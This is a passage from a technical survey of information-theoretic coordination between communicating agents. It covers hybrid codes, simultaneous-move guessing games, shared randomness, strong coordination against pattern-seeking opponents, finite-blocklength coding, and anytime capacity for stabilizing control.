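Choosing the sequence is the digital part, since it compresses a whole block at once. The rule x(s, w) is the analogue part and keeps each symbol tied to the observation of the same round. A suitable r exists if I(W; S) is below I(W; Y), and Cuff and Schieler conclude that the agents can achieve any distribution of the form

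P(s) P(w|s) P(x|w, s) P(y|x) P(v|w, y), with I(W; S) ≤ I(W; Y).

Separate design is the special case in which W consists of agent 2's action and an independently chosen channel symbol. Sending raw observations is another special case, in which W is constant.

In Cuff and Schieler's binary example, S is 1 with probability p, the channel flips bits with probability ε, and both X and V should differ from S in only a share d of rounds, where ε ≤ d ≤ p ≤ ½. They let W be a compressed version of the observations S that differs from S in exactly a share d of rounds. Agent 1 sends W, and agent 2 takes W as its actions. S is then a copy of W with bits flipped at rate d, and the channel output Y is a copy of W with bits flipped at rate ε. Because ε ≤ d, Y carries at least as much information about W as S does, which is the condition I(W; S) ≤ I(W; Y).

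For example, if p = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and d = 0.1, then W is 1 in an eighth of rounds, and picking it takes 0.25 bits per round, which is less than the 0.35 the channel can convey. With fair bits and ε = d = 0.11, both rates are 0.50, and both agents match the observation in 89% of rounds. Sending the raw bit, the simplest scheme, gets the same joint result in this second case, so the example shows an advantage only over separate design.

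### Hiding a message in useful work

Over a noiseless link, Y equals X. If W is the pair (X, V), the hybrid condition becomes

H(X) ≥ I(S; X, V),

and Cuff and Zhao prove that this is also necessary when both agents can look at whole blocks. The left side is the number of bits that agent 1's actions can carry per round. The right side is the number of bits needed to select a pair of action sequences, one for each agent, that suits the observations. The agents hold a common list of such pairs. Agent 1 finds a pair that fits and performs its first half. Agent 2 recognises the pair from that half and performs the second.

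One of Cuff and Zhao's examples involves two printers. The first has the document and has to mix three inks to make black. The second prints only black and can scan the page but has no copy of the document. For a page on which 80% of the dots are black and the rest white, the theorem determines how much ink the first printer can save. The first printer may ink only dots that are black in the document, and the two printers' actions together must determine every dot. So H(X) has to be at least h(0.2), or 0.72 bits per dot, and the first printer can achieve this by inking only 20% of the dots instead of 80%.

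For example, suppose the finished page is a row of five dots, exactly one of them white. The first printer inks the dot to the right of the white one, wrapping around to the first dot if the white one is last. The second printer sees the inked dot, infers that its left neighbour must stay white, and blackens the other three. The dot inked by the first printer is part of the finished page and also contains the whole message.

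### A guessing game with simultaneous moves

The second printer works on a page that the first has finished, but coordination is harder if both agents have to move at the same time. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2006) analyses repeated games in which a better-informed player can inform the other during play, and Cuff and Zhao describe its best-known example. In each round, nature draws a fair bit and two agents each choose a bit. They score 1 if all three bits match and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 knows nature's entire sequence in advance. Agent 2 sees nature's bit and agent 1's bit only after each round, and the agents have no other way to communicate.

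If agent 1 always copies nature and agent 2 guesses, they average 0.5. They can do better by signalling on alternate rounds. In odd rounds, agent 1 plays the bit that nature will draw next, and agent 2 plays that bit in the following round, so even rounds always succeed. In odd rounds, agent 1's bit and agent 2's guess each match nature's bit half the time, so a quarter of those rounds succeed. The average is (1 + ¼)/2, or 0.625.

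This scheme wastes rounds that might have succeeded. Agent 1 does better to signal when agent 2 is about to be wrong, because that round is lost anyway. A better scheme divides the game into blocks of three rounds, and agent 2 plays the bit that nature draws most often in the block for all three. With probability 3/4, agent 2 is wrong exactly once. Agent 1 uses that round to announce the majority bit of the next block and copies nature in the other two. With probability 1/4, nature draws three equal bits, and agent 1 makes the announcement in the last round, which lowers the block's expected score from 3 points to 2.5. After each block, agent 2 can see which round contained the announcement. The average score per round is (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 2.5)/3, or 0.708.

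To find the optimum, note that agent 1's moves are determined by nature's bits. Over n rounds, the two sequences together therefore have the same entropy as nature's sequence alone, which is n bits. Agent 2's move depends only on the past, so the uncertainty about nature's bit and agent 1's bit in a typical round is at most H(S, X|V). Hence H(S, X|V) must be at least 1. Given agent 2's bit, there are four possibilities for the other two bits, one of which wins. If it has probability g, the entropy is largest when the other three are equally likely, so the highest possible g satisfies

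h(g) + (1 − g) log₂ 3 = 1,

and is about 0.811. (Cuff and Zhao print 0.82.)

In the optimal strategy, each agent matches nature in 87% of rounds. When agent 2 is wrong, agent 1's bit serves only as a message and takes either value equally often. When agent 2 is right, agent 1 still deviates about 7% of the time, because rare deviations carry a lot of information for each point lost. The two cases together convey 0.45 bits of information per round, exactly the amount agent 2 needs to be right 87% of the time.

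The general condition for simultaneous moves over a noiseless link is

H(X|S, V) ≥ I(S; V),

where the left side measures the freedom that remains in agent 1's moves once nature's bits and agent 2's moves are fixed. Cuff and Zhao prove it with codes that use each block to announce agent 2's moves for the next one. Surprisingly, the optimum is the same if agent 2 never sees nature's past bits and has only agent 1's moves to go by, although the three-round scheme would no longer work.

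However, agent 1 needs to know each bit before the round begins. If it learned the bit only as the round began, anything it told agent 2 would be out of date by the next round, and the score would stay at 0.5. If agent 2 could instead see agent 1's move before choosing its own, it could copy that move and they would always win.

### The same game over a noisy channel

Now suppose that agent 2 sees each of agent 1's moves through a noisy channel. Le Treust's theorem covers an agent 1 that knows the whole sequence of observations and an agent 2 that is strictly causal, which means that it acts on past channel outputs only. A target distribution is achievable if and only if it has the form P(s) Q(x, v|s) P(y|x) and

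max [I(W; Y|V) − I(S; V, W)] ≥ 0,

where the maximum is over all ways of adding a further variable W that depends on S, X and V. As in a hybrid code, W stands for a code sequence that guides agent 1's moves.

The condition is easier to read if we split the second term into I(S; V) + I(S; W|V) and rearrange:

I(W; Y|V) − I(S; W|V) ≥ I(S; V).

The right side is the number of bits per round that agent 2 needs to choose its actions for the next block. I(W; Y|V) is the number of bits about the code sequence that agent 2 can read from the channel outputs, given its own actions. I(S; W|V) is subtracted because agent 1 must find a code sequence that both contains the message and suits the current observations. The code must therefore provide many alternative sequences for each message, and choosing among them uses up some of the bits that agent 2 can read. Over a noiseless link, the best W is X itself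 and the condition reduces to Cuff and Zhao's.

If X and Y are independent of S and V, the condition becomes I(S; V) ≤ I(X; Y), which is Shannon's separation. Le Treust also shows that tying the signal to the task can never increase the left side minus the right. If the agents can achieve certain frequencies of S and V with a signal that has to fit the task, they can also achieve them with an unrestricted signal. The converse is false. In the noiseless game, agent 2 could be right in every round if agent 1's moves didn't count, since the link carries one bit per round and agent 2 needs exactly one. Requiring agent 1 to match nature as well lowers the success rate to 81%.

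Le Treust applies the theorem to the game with a binary symmetric channel. He considers distributions in which all three bits match with probability γ and the three kinds of mismatch are equally likely. He gets a lower bound on the best γ by setting W = X, and an upper bound by letting agent 2 also see nature's past bits. The best γ is 0.81 without noise, between 0.54 and 0.575 at q = 0.25, and 0.25 at q = 0.5.

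With noise, however, this family does not contain the best strategy. At q = 0.5 the channel is useless, but agent 1 can still copy nature while agent 2 always plays 0, which scores 0.5. At q = 0.25, a score of at least 0.60 is achievable by the theorem. To be right in 60% of rounds, agent 2 needs 1 − h(0.4), or 0.029 bits per round. Agent 1 copies nature whenever agent 2 is right and signals only when agent 2 is wrong. In those rounds, a fair random bit W determines whether agent 1 plays agent 2's bit or the opposite. Agent 2 doesn't know which rounds contain signals, but the outputs still give it 0.032 bits per round about W, slightly more than it needs.

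Letting agent 2 see nature's past bits gives an upper limit of 0.65. The exact condition in that case is I(X; Y|S, V) ≥ I(S; V). The best strategy is again to signal only in rounds that are already lost. Deliberate deviations in winning rounds help when there is no noise, but not at q = 0.25, because agent 2 would mostly mistake them for flipped bits.

| Flip probability q | Agent 2 right, if agent 1's move doesn't count | All three match, Le Treust's family | All three match, best strategy |
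|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 81% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 54–57.5% | 60–65% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The second column also gives the best score for three matching bits if agent 2 can see the current channel output before it moves. Agent 1 then copies nature, agent 2 copies the output, and they win a fraction 1 − q of rounds. So the scores in the last column are lower because the agents move simultaneously, not because of noise alone.

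### Making the state easier to read

An agent's action can also change the quantity that the other agent needs to know. In a problem that Witsenhausen posed in 1968, agent 1 observes a normally distributed number and may shift it, with a penalty proportional to the square of the shift. Agent 2 sees the shifted number through Gaussian noise and has to estimate it, with a penalty equal to the squared error. Control theorists say that agent 1's action has a dual role, because it both regulates the number and informs agent 2 about it.

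Suppose the original number has variance 25, the noise has variance 1, and a shift of size u carries a penalty of 0.04u². If agent 1 leaves the number alone, the total penalty is 0.96, all from estimation error, and no linear rule does noticeably better. If agent 1 instead moves every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5, the average penalty for shifting is 0.40, and agent 2 only has to determine the sign, which it almost never gets wrong. Agent 1 has made the state itself simple enough to survive the noise, whereas a conventional design would describe the original state in a message and protect that message from errors.

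Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust (2024), in *Joint Communication and Control*, apply coordination codes to long sequences of such numbers. Agent 1 acts on each number as it arrives, while agent 2 waits for the whole sequence. Their hybrid strategy drives the estimation error to zero with much less shifting than the two-point rule requires. If all variables are normally distributed, the codes do no better than switching between linear rules, so the gain depends on the discrete part of the code.

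### Which cases have exact answers

These results differ in how far ahead agent 1 can look and how long agent 2 can wait. Le Treust solves the case in which agent 2 is strictly causal and the case in which it also sees the current output. Cuff and Schieler solve the reverse case, where agent 2 waits for the whole block but agent 1 knows only its observations so far, with or without the current one. *Empirical Coordination with Channel Feedback and Strictly Causal or Causal Encoding* (Le Treust, 2015) extends their result to channels with feedback. If neither agent can look ahead or wait, long codes do not help. *Causal Vector-valued Witsenhausen Counterexamples with Feedback* (Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering, 2024) proves for Witsenhausen's problem that the agents should then treat each round separately and at most alternate between two rules on an agreed schedule.

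An exact condition doesn't always lead to a known best strategy. In *Power-Estimation Trade-off of Vector-valued Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Decoder*, Le Treust and Oechtering (2022) study Witsenhausen's problem when agent 1 sees the whole sequence and agent 2 acts as outputs arrive. They derive the exact trade-off between the two costs in terms of two auxiliary variables like W. They don't know which variables are optimal, but the best they found combine a discrete variable for the sign with a Gaussian one.

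The least restricted case, in which agent 1 knows the whole block and agent 2 waits for all of it, still appears to be open in general. Hybrid codes show what is achievable, but nobody has proved that they are optimal. Le Treust lists three solved special cases: a perfect channel, a task in which agent 2 has to recover the observations without error, and source variables that are independent of the channel variables, where separation holds. He explains that the general case is difficult because the observations and the channel outputs act like two correlated sources in different places, and lossy compression of such sources is also an unsolved problem.

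*An Analysis of Capacity-Distortion Trade-Offs in Memoryless ISAC Systems* (2024) describes the same gap in a closely related problem, where a receiver must decode data and estimate the channel's state. The best scheme is known if the sender learns the state while transmitting. If the sender knows the state in advance, its code words already reveal part of it, so the receiver should need less extra description than the known scheme provides. How much less is an open question.

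## What shared randomness adds

Agents that share enough random bits, and have no private observations to respond to, can produce any joint behaviour without exchanging messages. Cuff and colleagues suggest that every agent use the same time stamp to seed a random number generator. Suppose two defenders have to occupy two different gates out of four, at random. They number the twelve ordered pairs of different gates. In every round the generator picks a pair, and the first defender goes to the first gate in the pair and the second defender to the second.

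Naming a pair of gates takes 3.58 shared bits. The defenders need fewer if the shared bits only split the gates into two halves, one for each defender, and each defender then picks a gate within its half by a private coin flip. In long blocks this takes 1.58 shared bits per round, and the figure stays below 2 however many gates there are.

None of this works when outside events determine one agent's part. Suppose they determine which gate agent 1 must guard, and only agent 1 sees them. The shared bits are independent of those events, so without a message agent 2 still goes to the same gate a quarter of the time. To avoid this, agent 1 has to send 0.415 bits per round, as in the task-sharing example.

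### An opponent who looks for patterns

An opponent now sees all past positions and attacks one gate each round. If agent 2 picks a random gate other than agent 1's, independently each round, any gate the opponent attacks is unguarded half the time.

The three-round code from the task-sharing example does worse, because agent 2 stays at one gate for three rounds at a time. If agent 1 picks at random among the gates it will not need, every pair of different gates occurs equally often in the long run, so the code achieves empirical coordination. But after the first round of a block, an opponent that has worked out the pattern knows where agent 2 will be for the next two rounds. If it attacks one of the other three gates at random, it succeeds two times out of three.

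Strong coordination rules this out. It compares the distribution of entire n-round sequences with that of n independent draws from the target, and requires the total variation distance between them to go to zero as n grows. Cuff (2012) explains in *Distributed Channel Synthesis* why this distance is useful. For any test that tries to distinguish the agents' moves from truly random ones, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least one minus the distance, so when the distance is tiny, the test is hardly better than guessing. The expected value of any bounded payoff also changes very little, so an attack plan based on past positions succeeds about as often as it would against truly random defenders.

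Shared random bits don't help with empirical coordination. Suppose a code uses them and misses the target frequencies by 0.01 on average. This is an average over all values of the shared bits, so with at least one value the code must miss by 0.01 or less on average. The agents can build that value into the code, so they don't need shared randomness.

The argument fails for strong coordination because distance from randomness doesn't average in this way. If the seed is fixed, agent 2 always draws on one known list of action sequences, which an opponent can recognise. A mixture of many such lists can look perfectly random even though no single list does.

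### Exchanging message bits for shared bits

Cuff calls the general problem channel synthesis because the two agents together imitate a noisy channel that turns agent 1's observation S into agent 2's action V. They use a noiseless link to produce noise with prescribed statistics. This is the reverse of the problem in Shannon's coding theorem, where coding makes a noisy channel behave like a noiseless one.

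Let R be the rate of the message and R₀ the rate of shared random bits, both in bits per round. Cuff proves that the agents can achieve strong coordination if and only if (apart from boundary cases) there is a random quantity U with

R ≥ I(S; U) and R + R₀ ≥ I(S, V; U),

where S and V must be independent once U is known. U is one entry in a common plan, and it accounts for everything that the observation and the action have in common.

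To build the code, the agents prepare a random list of 2^(n(R + R₀)) plan sequences. The shared bits select a part of the list containing 2^(nR) of them. Agent 1 chooses a sequence from that part that suits its observations and sends the sequence's number. Agent 2 looks up the sequence and draws each action at random, with probabilities that depend on the plan entry for that round. Each part must be long enough to contain a suitable sequence, which gives the condition on R. The whole list must be long enough for the resulting behaviour to cover the plausible sequences evenly, which gives the condition on R + R₀.

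With no shared random bits, the required message rate is Wyner's common information, the smallest possible I(S, V; U). With enough shared bits, it falls to I(S; V), the same rate as for empirical coordination, and H(V|S) shared bits per round are always enough. In the four-gate example, the message takes 1.58 bits per round with no shared bits, 1 bit with 0.58 shared bits per round, and 0.415 bits with 1.58. As the number of gates grows, the message rate approaches zero with ample shared randomness and 2 bits with none.

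In another of Cuff's examples, agent 1 observes a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in each round, and agent 2 should copy it in a random fifth of the rounds and stand aside in the others. If the shared bits determine which rounds these are, agent 1 sends its observation only in those rounds, which takes 0.2 bits per round on average. Without shared bits, the message also has to convey which rounds to use, and even the best code needs 0.72 bits per round.

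The exchange is gradual if the target is a binary symmetric channel. Suppose S is a fair bit and V should differ from it in 11% of rounds, at random. The best U is also a fair bit. It differs from S with probability p₁, V differs from U with probability p₂, and the two stages together have to produce the 11%. The conditions are then

R ≥ 1 − h(p₁) and R + R₀ ≥ 1 + h(0.11) − h(p₁) − h(p₂).

| Shared random bits R₀ | Message bits R | Agent 2's private random bits |
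|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the top row, agent 1 generates 0.18 random bits per round and includes them in its message. Sharing those bits beforehand shortens the message by 0.18 bits. Another 0.32 shared bits shorten it by only 0.18 more, because they mostly replace random bits that agent 2 could have generated privately.

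How many shared bits the agents need also depends on what the opponent can observe. If it overhears the messages, the agents have to encrypt them, and R₀ alone must be at least I(S, V; U). With four gates, a message of 0.415 bits per round then requires 2 shared bits instead of 1.58. But Cuff shows that if the opponent can only analyse stretches of play of some fixed length, and the agents use much longer blocks, the agents need no shared bits and a message rate of I(S; V) is enough. The three-round code is easy to exploit because its blocks are short.

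### Noise as a source of randomness

On a noisy link, agent 2 doesn't have to generate all the randomness in its actions, because the channel noise supplies some of it. For example, with the same target and a binary symmetric channel with q = 0.11, agent 1 can send its bit without error correction and agent 2 can copy the bit it receives. The channel randomly flips 11% of the bits, exactly as the target requires. The agents therefore achieve perfect strong coordination without shared bits, private coin flips or long blocks.

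In a separate design, the agents remove the channel's noise with an error-correcting code and then have to imitate that noise. The channel's capacity is 0.50 bits per use, so with one use per round they need 0.50 shared random bits per round (bottom row of the table).

In *Strong Coordination over Noisy Channels*, Obead, Kliewer and Vellambi (2018) study two general schemes that reuse the noise. In their separate scheme, agent 1 protects the number of the plan sequence with an error-correcting code. After decoding, agent 2 knows which code word agent 1 sent and can work out which bits the channel flipped. The flips are nearly independent of the message and contain h(q) random bits per channel use, which agent 2 can use instead of private coin flips. This does not help in the example with q = 0.11, because agent 1 needs all the random bits when it encodes and only agent 2 learns the flips.

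In the joint scheme, agent 1 chooses a plan sequence and a channel sequence correlated with it. Agent 2 decodes the plan, then picks each action using both the plan entry and the raw channel output Y. The channel noise therefore affects the action directly, so agent 2 needs only H(V|U, Y) private random bits per round instead of H(V|U).

Obead and colleagues compare the schemes on a fair bit that agent 2 should miss in 40% of rounds, with one channel use per round. They count all the random bits that the agents have to supply, shared and private. Over a perfect link, the agents need h(0.4), or 0.97 bits per round. For both schemes, the formulas give 0.50 at q = 0.1 and 0.12 at q = 0.276, so the agents supply less randomness on the noisier channel. The joint scheme also has a much lower message rate than the separate one up to q = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2, which is 0.276 for a target with p = 0.4.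 At q = 0.1, the joint scheme's rate is 0.05 bits per round, compared with 0.53 for the separate scheme. On channels with q above that limit, the joint scheme needs more random bits than the separate one, at least with the small alphabets for which they calculated it.

Obead and colleagues conclude that separate design is suboptimal, but their comparison at q = 0.1 is weaker evidence than it looks. They set p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.375 in the separate scheme, so that its message uses the full capacity. Their conditions also allow p₁ = 0.375 and p₂ = 0.1, and with those values the separate scheme needs 0.50 random bits and a message rate of 0.05, just like the joint scheme. The unprotected bit at q = 0.11 is clearer evidence against separation, because the joint approach saves half a shared bit per round and no choice of p₁ and p₂ removes that advantage.

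The joint scheme is provably optimal in two cases. If the observation fully determines agent 2's action, the agents need a capacity above H(V) but no randomness. If the channel's output is a fixed function of its input, there is no noise to exploit, and the noiseless theory applies with the channel's capacity as a limit on R. As of 2018, it was not known whether the scheme is optimal in general. Obead and colleagues also give a construction that achieves the same rates as their random codes using polar codes, which are fast to encode and decode.

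### When the signals are visible too

An opponent with a radio receiver may see the transmitted symbols as well as the actions. In that case the agents may want all four sequences S, X, Y and V to look like independent draws from a joint target, where X is the channel input. Cervia, Luzzi and colleagues (2017), in *Strong Coordination of Signals and Actions over Noisy Channels*, derive an inner bound, which describes what their codes achieve, and an outer bound, which no code can exceed. Both use distributions of the same form as hybrid codes, with U in the role of W, and both require R₀ ≥ I(U; S, X, V|Y). They differ in one condition:

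- inner bound: I(U; S) ≤ I(U; Y)
- outer bound: I(U; S) ≤ I(X; Y)

The inner condition is the one for hybrid codes. The outer bound only requires that the plan contain no more information about the observations than the channel conveys about its input. Since U affects Y only through X, I(U; Y) cannot exceed I(X; Y), and it is smaller when the plan leaves part of the input undetermined. Nobody had shown by then whether codes can use that difference. A similar gap remains for empirical coordination, so the demand for randomness does not cause the gap here.

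The longer paper by Cervia, Luzzi and colleagues (2018), *Strong Coordination of Signals and Actions over Noisy Channels with two-sided State Information*, gives exact answers for the three special cases already solved for empirical coordination, including the one where the signals are independent of the task. In all three, the achievable distributions are the same as for empirical coordination if the agents share enough random bits.

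Making the signals independent of the task can require a lot of shared randomness. With a target of 11% and q = 0.11, sending the unprotected bit requires no shared bits, but anyone who listens learns agent 1's observation. If the signals must look like random bits unrelated to S and V, the inner bound requires 1.5 shared bits per round. One bit hides agent 2's action, and the remaining half bit makes the code words look like random noise.

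### Setting up a seed and keeping it synchronised

Shared random bits use none of the link's capacity during the task, so it can make sense to replace message bits with a larger number of shared random bits. Two robots can load the same seed before they set out and compute new random numbers from the seed and the round number. If they face an opponent, the seed has to be secret, so a public time stamp is not enough. A short seed also provides fewer truly random bits than the theorems assume, so the robots rely on the opponent being unable to reconstruct the numbers computed from it.

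A team without a shared seed can sometimes create shared random bits during play. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, study a repeated game in which team members see each other's moves exactly and the opponent sees them through a noisy channel. The players randomise their moves privately, then apply the same hash function to the record of past moves to get a shorter string that is almost independent of what the opponent saw. They use this string to coordinate later moves. How many shared bits they can create depends on how random their moves are and how poorly the opponent sees them, so the supply is limited.

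The agents must also use the same random numbers at the same time. If one of the two defenders in the opening example miscounts by one round, its numbers are unrelated to its partner's, and both go to the same gate a quarter of the time. In a scheme with messages, agent 2 would look up a correctly received number in the wrong part of the list. Agents that advance the generator whenever a message arrives will lose synchronisation the first time a message is lost. Advancing it by the clock avoids this, as long as the clocks agree. If the clocks drift apart, the agents can only resynchronise by sending messages over the same unreliable link.

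## Deadlines, feedback and two-way exchange

Most of the codes described so far reach their limits only in very long blocks, which agents may not have time to send. With q = 0.11 the capacity is 0.50 bits per channel use, but two agents that must act after 100 uses can't reliably send 50 bits. If they accept one wrong message in a thousand, they can send about 24.

### What fits into a short block

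Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, worked out the price of a deadline. Let M be the number of messages the sender can choose from, so that one block conveys log₂ M bits, and let ε be the accepted chance of decoding the wrong one. On a binary symmetric channel, the best code for n uses achieves

log₂ M ≈ nC − √(nV) Q⁻¹(ε) + ½ log₂ n,

where Q⁻¹(ε) is again the normal quantile. The error of this approximation stays bounded however long the block is. The quantity V, the channel dispersion, measures how much the damage varies from one use to the next. Here it equals

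V = q(1 − q) [log₂((1 − q)/q)]².

At q = 0.11, V is 0.891, and for ε = 0.001 the quantile is 3.09. With n = 100, the three terms give 50.0 − 29.2 + 3.3 = 24.1 bits.

The second term comes from the varying number of flips. On average 11 of the 100 bits flip, with a standard deviation of 3.1. A code that fails once in a thousand blocks must correct up to 3.09 standard deviations above the average, or nearly 21 flips. Each extra flip reduces the message the block can carry by log₂(0.89/0.11), about 3 bits, because the decoder has to allow for many more error patterns. The 9.7 extra flips therefore reduce it by 29 bits.

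With message loss, V is only e(1 − e) and the logarithmic term disappears. The table compares two channels at ε = 0.001, each with a capacity of half a bit per use.

| Channel uses | Capacity × uses | Bits conveyed, flips with q = 0.11 | Bits conveyed, loss with e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 24 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 413 | 451 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,716 | 4,845 |

Two channels with the same capacity can perform very differently under a deadline. The channel with flips takes about 3,200 uses to reach 90% of capacity.

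Polyanskiy and colleagues also computed strict upper and lower bounds. At q = 0.11 the bounds are mostly within three or four bits of each other, and the approximation is very accurate beyond about 200 channel uses. According to *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024), some well-known codes already perform very close to the approximation at short lengths, so better engineering can't recover much of the shortfall.

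The formula gives about 5 bits at ε = 0.001 for the 42 channel uses available in the rendezvous, though it is only a rough guide at this length. That is enough to name one of the 16 cells once, and the episode is nearly over by then.

### Sending each observation at once

At the opposite extreme, agent 1 transmits every observation immediately and agent 2 acts on whatever arrives. Sending observations without error protection is optimal for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and for a Gaussian observation on a Gaussian channel.

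Suppose agent 1 observes a normally distributed number with variance σ², and agent 2 has to estimate it with the smallest possible mean squared error. They may use the channel once, with signal power P and noise power N. Agent 1 multiplies the number by √(P/σ²), which gives the signal the permitted power, and sends it. Agent 2 scales the output back down to get its best estimate. The mean squared error is

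D = σ² / (1 + P/N).

No code, even one with unlimited delay, can achieve a lower error than one multiplication at each end. Describing the number with error D takes ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits, and the channel carries ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits. Setting the two equal gives the same D that the multiplications achieve.

Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003), in *To Code, or Not to Code*, found out when this happens. Apart from degenerate cases, symbol-by-symbol transmission is optimal if the scheme uses the channel's full information rate and the following two conditions hold:

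- The cost of sending a symbol x has to be a linear function of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs that x produces and the channel's overall outputs. This divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another.
- The loss d(s, v) from estimating v when the truth is s has to be proportional to −log₂ p(s|v), plus any term that depends only on s. Large losses must therefore go with truths that are improbable given the estimate.

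In the Gaussian case, both expressions are quadratic, which matches a power limit and a squared-error penalty.

Small changes to the setup can make uncoded transmission suboptimal. If the agents may use the channel twice per number, sending the number twice and averaging gives an error of σ²/(1 + 2P/N), while the lowest achievable error is σ²/(1 + P/N)². At P = 3N, that is a seventh of the original variance instead of a sixteenth. *Joint Source-Channel Coding with Time-Varying Channel and Side-Information* (2013) shows that uncoded transmission also stops being optimal when agent 2 has a related observation. If the channel's strength fluctuates and agent 2 has no such observation, uncoded transmission remains optimal, but designing the source and channel codes separately is not.

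Gastpar and colleagues prove that for some mismatched pairs of source and channel, no code of any finite length reaches the optimum. Agents with a deadline have to compare schemes of equal delay, and in that comparison uncoded transmission does better than its long-run performance suggests. *To code or not to code revisited* reports that in short blocks, even when source and channel are mismatched, uncoded transmission can outperform both separately designed source and channel codes and the best performance that random-coding arguments guarantee for joint design.

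### A state that keeps changing

In these examples each observation is independent of the last. If the task state evolves, agent 1 can use what agent 2 already knows. *Optimal Linear Joint Source-Channel Coding with Delay Constraint* (2012) cites a result that if each state depends only on the previous one and agent 2 must act without delay, the best encoder needs only the current observation and the decoder's current state. But agent 1 doesn't know that state when the link is noisy and has no feedback.

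An evolving state can also make old errors grow. Let s be the deviation of a vehicle from its course. Agent 1 sees the deviation and agent 2 steers, and

s(t+1) = λ s(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where u is agent 2's correction and w is a disturbance between −b/2 and b/2. The growth factor λ is greater than 1, so a deviation that nobody corrects grows exponentially.

How many bits per step does agent 2 need? Suppose it knows that s lies in an interval of width Δ. One step later the interval is λΔ wide, whatever agent 2 does, because a correction only shifts it. An R-bit message can divide this interval into at most 2^R parts, and at least one of them has a width of λΔ/2^R or more. If R is below log₂ λ, the worst-case uncertainty grows at every step, and agent 2 can't correct a deviation that it doesn't know. If R is above log₂ λ, the width stays constant once

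λΔ/2^R + b = Δ, or Δ = b / (1 − λ2^(−R)).

The agents therefore need at least log₂ λ bits per step, and slightly more to keep the interval from growing under constant disturbances.

Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example with λ = 1.5 and b = 1, where the minimum is 0.585 bits per step. Agent 1 sends the sign of s over a noiseless one-bit link, and agent 2 shifts the state by 1.5 in the opposite direction. A state between 0 and 2 grows to between 0 and 3, the disturbance widens this to between −0.5 and 3.5, and the correction brings it back to between −2 and 2. Negative states behave symmetrically, so the deviation never exceeds 2.

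If several quantities grow, the number of bits the agents need per step is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of all growth factors above 1. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) traces this result to Tatikonda and Mitter. Unusually regular disturbances can require fewer bits. With λ = 4 and a disturbance that is always +1 or −1, the formula gives 2 bits per step, but one is enough because agent 1 only has to report which disturbance occurred.

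### Why capacity is not enough

On a noisy channel, the agents still need a capacity of at least log₂ λ, but Sahai and Mitter show by a counterexample that this isn't sufficient. In their example, agent 1 can send a real number with unlimited precision in each step, so the capacity is infinite, but half of the numbers get lost. The best strategy is for agent 1 to send the deviation itself and for agent 2 to cancel it whenever it arrives.

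With λ = 1.5, a run of k losses multiplies the deviation by 1.5^k and its square by 2.25^k. Such a run has probability 2^(−k), so it contributes a term of order (2.25/2)^k = 1.125^k to the average squared deviation, which grows without limit. The average absolute deviation stays bounded because its terms are of order (1.5/2)^k = 0.75^k. So the same link can be good enough for a reward function that penalizes absolute deviation but useless for one that penalizes squared deviation.

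Delay alone does not cause the problem. Sahai and Mitter add an outsider who estimates a deviation that somebody else is already keeping under control. The outsider does reasonably well over the same lossy link and without any delay, because its mistakes, unlike Agent 2's, do not affect the next state.

What matters is how quickly agent 2 corrects its beliefs about the past. In Sahai and Mitter's definition, R new bits enter the encoder at every step, and the decoder keeps revising its estimates of all earlier bits. The scheme has anytime reliability α if, for every delay d, the probability that any bit at least d steps old is still wrong is at most

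K × 2^(−αd)

for some constant K. The anytime capacity C_any(α) is the highest rate at which this is possible. It never exceeds ordinary capacity, and on memoryless channels it approaches ordinary capacity as α goes to zero.

Suppose the agents want to keep the average of |s|^η bounded, where η = 2 stands for squared deviations. A mistake made d steps ago has grown by a factor of λ^d, and its contribution to |s|^η by 2^(dη log₂ λ). Its probability has to fall at least as fast. The necessary condition is

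C_any(η log₂ λ) ≥ log₂ λ,

where agent 1 may use noiseless feedback of the channel outputs. With such feedback, a slightly stronger condition is also sufficient. In the example, squared deviations require α = 2 × 0.585 = 1.17. A run of d losses has probability 2^(−d), so no scheme can achieve more than α = 1. Absolute deviations require only 0.585.

To prove necessity, Sahai and Mitter turn any successful pair of agents into a communication system by encoding message bits as disturbances to a simulated vehicle. Agent 2 can keep the vehicle on course only by cancelling these disturbances, so its corrections reveal the bits, and the estimate of each bit becomes more certain as the bit gets older.

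Capacity remains useful as a limit that no scheme can beat. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* (2025) extends this limit to nonlinear systems in continuous time, but repeats that capacity is too lenient a measure for control. A single reliability is also not enough if the state has several unstable parts, so the second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* replaces it with a region of rates and reliabilities. This calls for a form of unequal error protection, in which some bits get stronger protection than others.

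### What feedback changes

Suppose agent 1 learns without error, one step later, what agent 2 received. This feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, but it can make codes much simpler and faster. If each bit is lost with probability e, agent 1 can repeat each bit until it arrives. This takes 1/(1 − e) channel uses per bit on average, so it achieves the capacity of 1 − e without a block code.

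With flips, agents can use short blocks and repeat the ones that fail, provided that agent 2 can detect failures. Polyanskiy and colleagues calculate that for 1,000-bit messages on a binary symmetric channel with a capacity of ½, the best failure rate is surprisingly high, at 1.7%. The agents then need about 2,200 uses per message on average. A single block that fails only once in a million would take about 2,400. (If the reply can also get lost, agent 1 may not know whether agent 2 has the message.)

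The gain is largest on the Gaussian channel. After the first transmission, agent 1 knows agent 2's estimate and therefore its error. It scales up this error to the permitted power and sends it, and agent 2 subtracts its estimate of the error. Each use divides the remaining variance by 1 + P/N, so after n uses it is

σ² / (1 + P/N)ⁿ,

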